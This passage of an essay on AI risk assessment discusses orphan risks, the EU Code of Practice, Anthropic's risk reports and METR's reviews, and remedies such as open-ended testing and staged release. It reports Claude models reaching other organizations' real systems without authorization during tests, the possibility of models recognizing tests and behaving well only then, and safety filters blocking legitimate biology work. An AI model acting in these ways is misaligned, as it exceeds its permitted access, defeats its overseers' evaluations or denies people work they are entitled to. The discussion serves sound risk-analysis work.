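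Maynard sees little evidence that the danger from persuasion had suddenly grown in the meantime, and thinks regulators were the reason for its return. He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in a company's framework: whether the company can measure the risk, whether it is severe enough, whether outsiders can audit it, and how much managing it would hurt the company's competitive position. He calls the excluded risks "orphan risks". The persuasion case is good evidence that a company's list depends on more than what its experts know. It is weaker evidence about unknown unknowns, since OpenAI had thought of persuasion before dropping it.

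The EU's AI Act is one of the laws behind the change, and companies can comply with it by signing its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For the most capable models, the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a wider list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking into account research, information about similar models, and serious incidents and near misses. They then decide which of these risks their model poses and write scenarios for each. They must run some open-ended tests for unexpected behavior and include a safety margin in their limits on acceptable risk.

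Signatories have to search beyond the four named risks, which is a clear advance on the frameworks, but they still largely decide how far to search. California's law has a different weakness. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less.

### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had scored. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has few binding commitments, but that Anthropic is to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months.

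Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats detected misalignment separately from misalignment that Anthropic's tests may have missed. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across most situations without anyone having noticed. It bases this on experience with its earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each of these alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall conclusion depends on combining them.

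The combined strength of the grounds for doubting that a model has hidden misalignment depends on whether they could all fail together. If each of four independent grounds cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. But if models can recognize tests and behave well during them, the records of earlier models and the tests of the current one could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

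Hidden misalignment is still a known unknown, because Anthropic has thought of it and is estimating how likely it is. Anthropic addresses completeness in a separate claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient", which takes up about two pages of a 186-page report, by the count in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also worsened an earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, after discovering that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, had had a gap for eleven months. The earlier rating had been too favorable because nobody knew about the gap at the time.

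METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

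That doubt makes the rating much weaker evidence. Suppose a method produces a "low" rating in 90% of low-risk cases and 60% of high-risk cases. A reader who thought low and high risk equally likely beforehand should be only 60% sure that the risk is low after seeing a "low" rating. If the method produced that rating in just 5% of high-risk cases, the same reader could be about 95% sure.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

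METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk of sabotage was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the February report inadequate. By November, METR still considered the risk low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

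The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited has the advantage of not requiring a complete list of risks. A model that can't carry out a long plan can't cause a disaster by any route that requires one, including routes nobody has imagined. The argument weakens as models become more capable. It also fails if an unimagined route requires less skill than people assumed, or if a human supplies the ability the model lacks.

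Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, would want developers to rely less on tests of the finished model. They criticize developers who present an AI system as safe to deploy because they can't find problems with it. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because engineers reduced the risk at every stage of design, not merely because the planes didn't crash in tests. The comparison is a fair criticism of relying on a final test, but it is harder to follow as advice, because developers understand the effect of a training decision much less well than engineers understand the effect of a thicker wing spar.

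### What each remedy can reach

Separating scenario writers from underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, is one way to improve an assessment, and developers and regulators have several others. Of the six compared here, three each help mainly with one problem, either biased numbers or missing scenarios, and three can help with both.

| Remedy | Biased numbers | Missing scenarios | Evidence |
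|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended testing | Little help | Helps | Has uncovered unexpected AI behavior |
| Strength-of-knowledge ratings | Flag weak estimates without correcting them | Little help | Mostly expert opinion |
| Scoring rubrics | May help | Little help, and may narrow the search | Indirect, from research on judgment |
| Incident reporting | Helps with frequent events | Helps after the first occurrence | Good for reactors, early for AI |
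| Safety margins | Help if the error is smaller than the margin | Help if a general barrier holds | Reactor accidents, with successes and failures |
| Staged release | Helps with frequent harms | Helps if early users meet the problem | A few cases, with mixed results |

**Open-ended testing** has the best record of finding problems that nobody had listed. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment through a stray question, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the flattering version of GPT-4o that the company's automated tests missed. OpenAI released it anyway, so a company also needs a rule for responding when testers are uneasy. In June METR (2026) reported using eight open-ended challenge tasks, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, though these explore what models can do more than what they might do unasked. Testers who find no problem can't estimate the probability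 that one exists unless they know how likely they were to find it if it did.

**Strength-of-knowledge ratings** show how well supported a probability is. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends labeling the knowledge behind each probability strong, moderate or weak. In the power-grid scenario, assessors might rate their knowledge of the model's capability strong and their knowledge of attackers' intentions weak. Decision-makers would then know which step to investigate, and that the total of 1 in 400 is partly a guess. Like Lohn's belief and plausibility, the ratings distinguish an estimate based on almost nothing from one based on good data. Assessors can also give a range, such as 25% to 50%.

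Assessors may do careful work and still receive a rating of "weak" because their data are poor. But the ratings are also judgments and can inherit the same biases. One of the usual criteria is whether experts agree, but Cooke found that agreement didn't predict how well a panel performed. Wilson and colleagues cite some consensus among risk researchers that a probability with such a rating is more informative and trustworthy than one with other descriptions of uncertainty. They say that their proposed report card still needs testing. In the field they reviewed, AI tools for hiring, 75% of the evaluations gave results without any estimate of how much they might vary, so even simpler reporting would be an improvement.

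**Scoring rubrics** replace a broad judgment with narrower questions. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes 64 observable factors for organizations that use AI. To assess the risk that a system will treat people unfairly, assessors record whether anyone has tested it for bias, how varied the affected population is, and how often similar incidents have occurred, instead of estimating the likelihood directly. This should leave less room for a manager to choose a convenient number, and an auditor can check the answers. In support, the paper cites earlier research which found that breaking up a judgment improves its accuracy.

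Much of the subjectivity moves into the choice of factors and the way their scores combine. Murphy and Matthews add the scores, so a system that does well on 60 factors and terribly on four could still get a reassuring total, even if any of the four could cause a disaster. Assessors who use the same rubric will also agree more often, even if the rubric is wrong. Murphy and Matthews don't intend their list of risks to be exhaustive, but busy assessors may treat it that way, much as the hospital pharmacists' group set aside a concern that didn't fit its procedure.

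**Incident reporting** can correct both the probability estimates and the list of risks, but only after something has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it can be to find the incidents. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

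Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and no further incident of similar severity turned up. An assessor using the July count would have had a figure that was a quarter too low. The incidents also showed that a test environment thought to be isolated may not be, which is useful to know for any assessment that relies on one. METR's 2025 review had recommended tracking incidents, but tracking would not give advance warning of a catastrophe that no smaller incidents precede.

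If assessors add a **safety margin** by multiplying their risk estimate by ten before comparing it with a limit, the decision is protected against a panel estimate that is too low by up to a factor of ten, but not against an unlisted hazard that adds more than that. An early warning threshold, such as Anthropic's for automated research, is also a safety margin because it is meant to leave time to act before a capability becomes dangerous, but it covers only the capability it measures. A barrier such as an isolated computer can stop harmful actions that nobody foresaw, but only if the isolation works, and it failed in the four cybersecurity incidents.

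**Staged release** limits the damage while developers learn. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* reports that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had such models in February and made them generally available in June, with stronger safeguards. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in the meantime. He has an interest in saying so, but the benefit is plausible, and it doesn't depend on the early users discovering anything.

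A small release is less effective at discovering problems. If 50 firms use a model for four months without a serious accident, they accumulate about 17 years of use between them. By the rule of 3/n, this rules out only accident rates above roughly one per firm every six years. The firms also got the model early because they are trustworthy, so their experience gives almost no evidence about what criminals would do with it. OpenAI's small trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o with ordinary users didn't reveal the problem either.

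### How much caution the unimagined can justify

One objection to allowing for unlisted risks is that nobody can measure them, so anyone who wants more caution can assume they are larger. Suppose an unlisted catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If its probability is 1 in 10,000, avoiding it is worth up to $1 billion, and if its probability is 1 in 100, up to $100 billion. No observation shows which probability is right. Barnard made the same point about Lindley's ε. The argument for caution would also apply to nearly every new technology, including ones that turned out to be harmless.

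A precaution is worth only as much as the risk it removes. Even if the probability is 1 in 100, a precaution that removes a hundredth of that risk is worth $1 billion, not $100 billion. A developer that withholds a model may remove little risk if competitors will soon release a similar one. The alternatives to releasing a model also have unlisted risks, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out about the alternatives to reactors. Withholding a useful system, for example, may lead to deaths in ways nobody has listed.

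Steele and Stefánsson point out that some situations are more likely than others to bring surprises. Developers and regulators can therefore decide how cautious to be based on facts that people can argue about, such as how many systems a model has access to and how hard its effects are to undo. They can then reduce the safety margin as they gain experience.

The drawbacks of caution are usually easier to observe than the risks an assessment leaves out. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block enough legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point. The NRC faced a similar problem with reactors, and its 1995 policy aimed in part to use risk assessment to reduce unnecessary conservatism in its rules. Where analysts understand a risk well, they can use their estimates to show that a precaution isn't worth keeping.

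These replies are most persuasive for precautions that are temporary or impose little burden, such as a staged release. They are much less persuasive for a permanent ban that rests only on dangers nobody can describe, because no amount of safe experience would count against it. A developer or regulator can avoid this problem by stating in advance what evidence would lead it to loosen a restriction and how much risk it will accept. Every company in Stelling and colleagues' review scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would accept.
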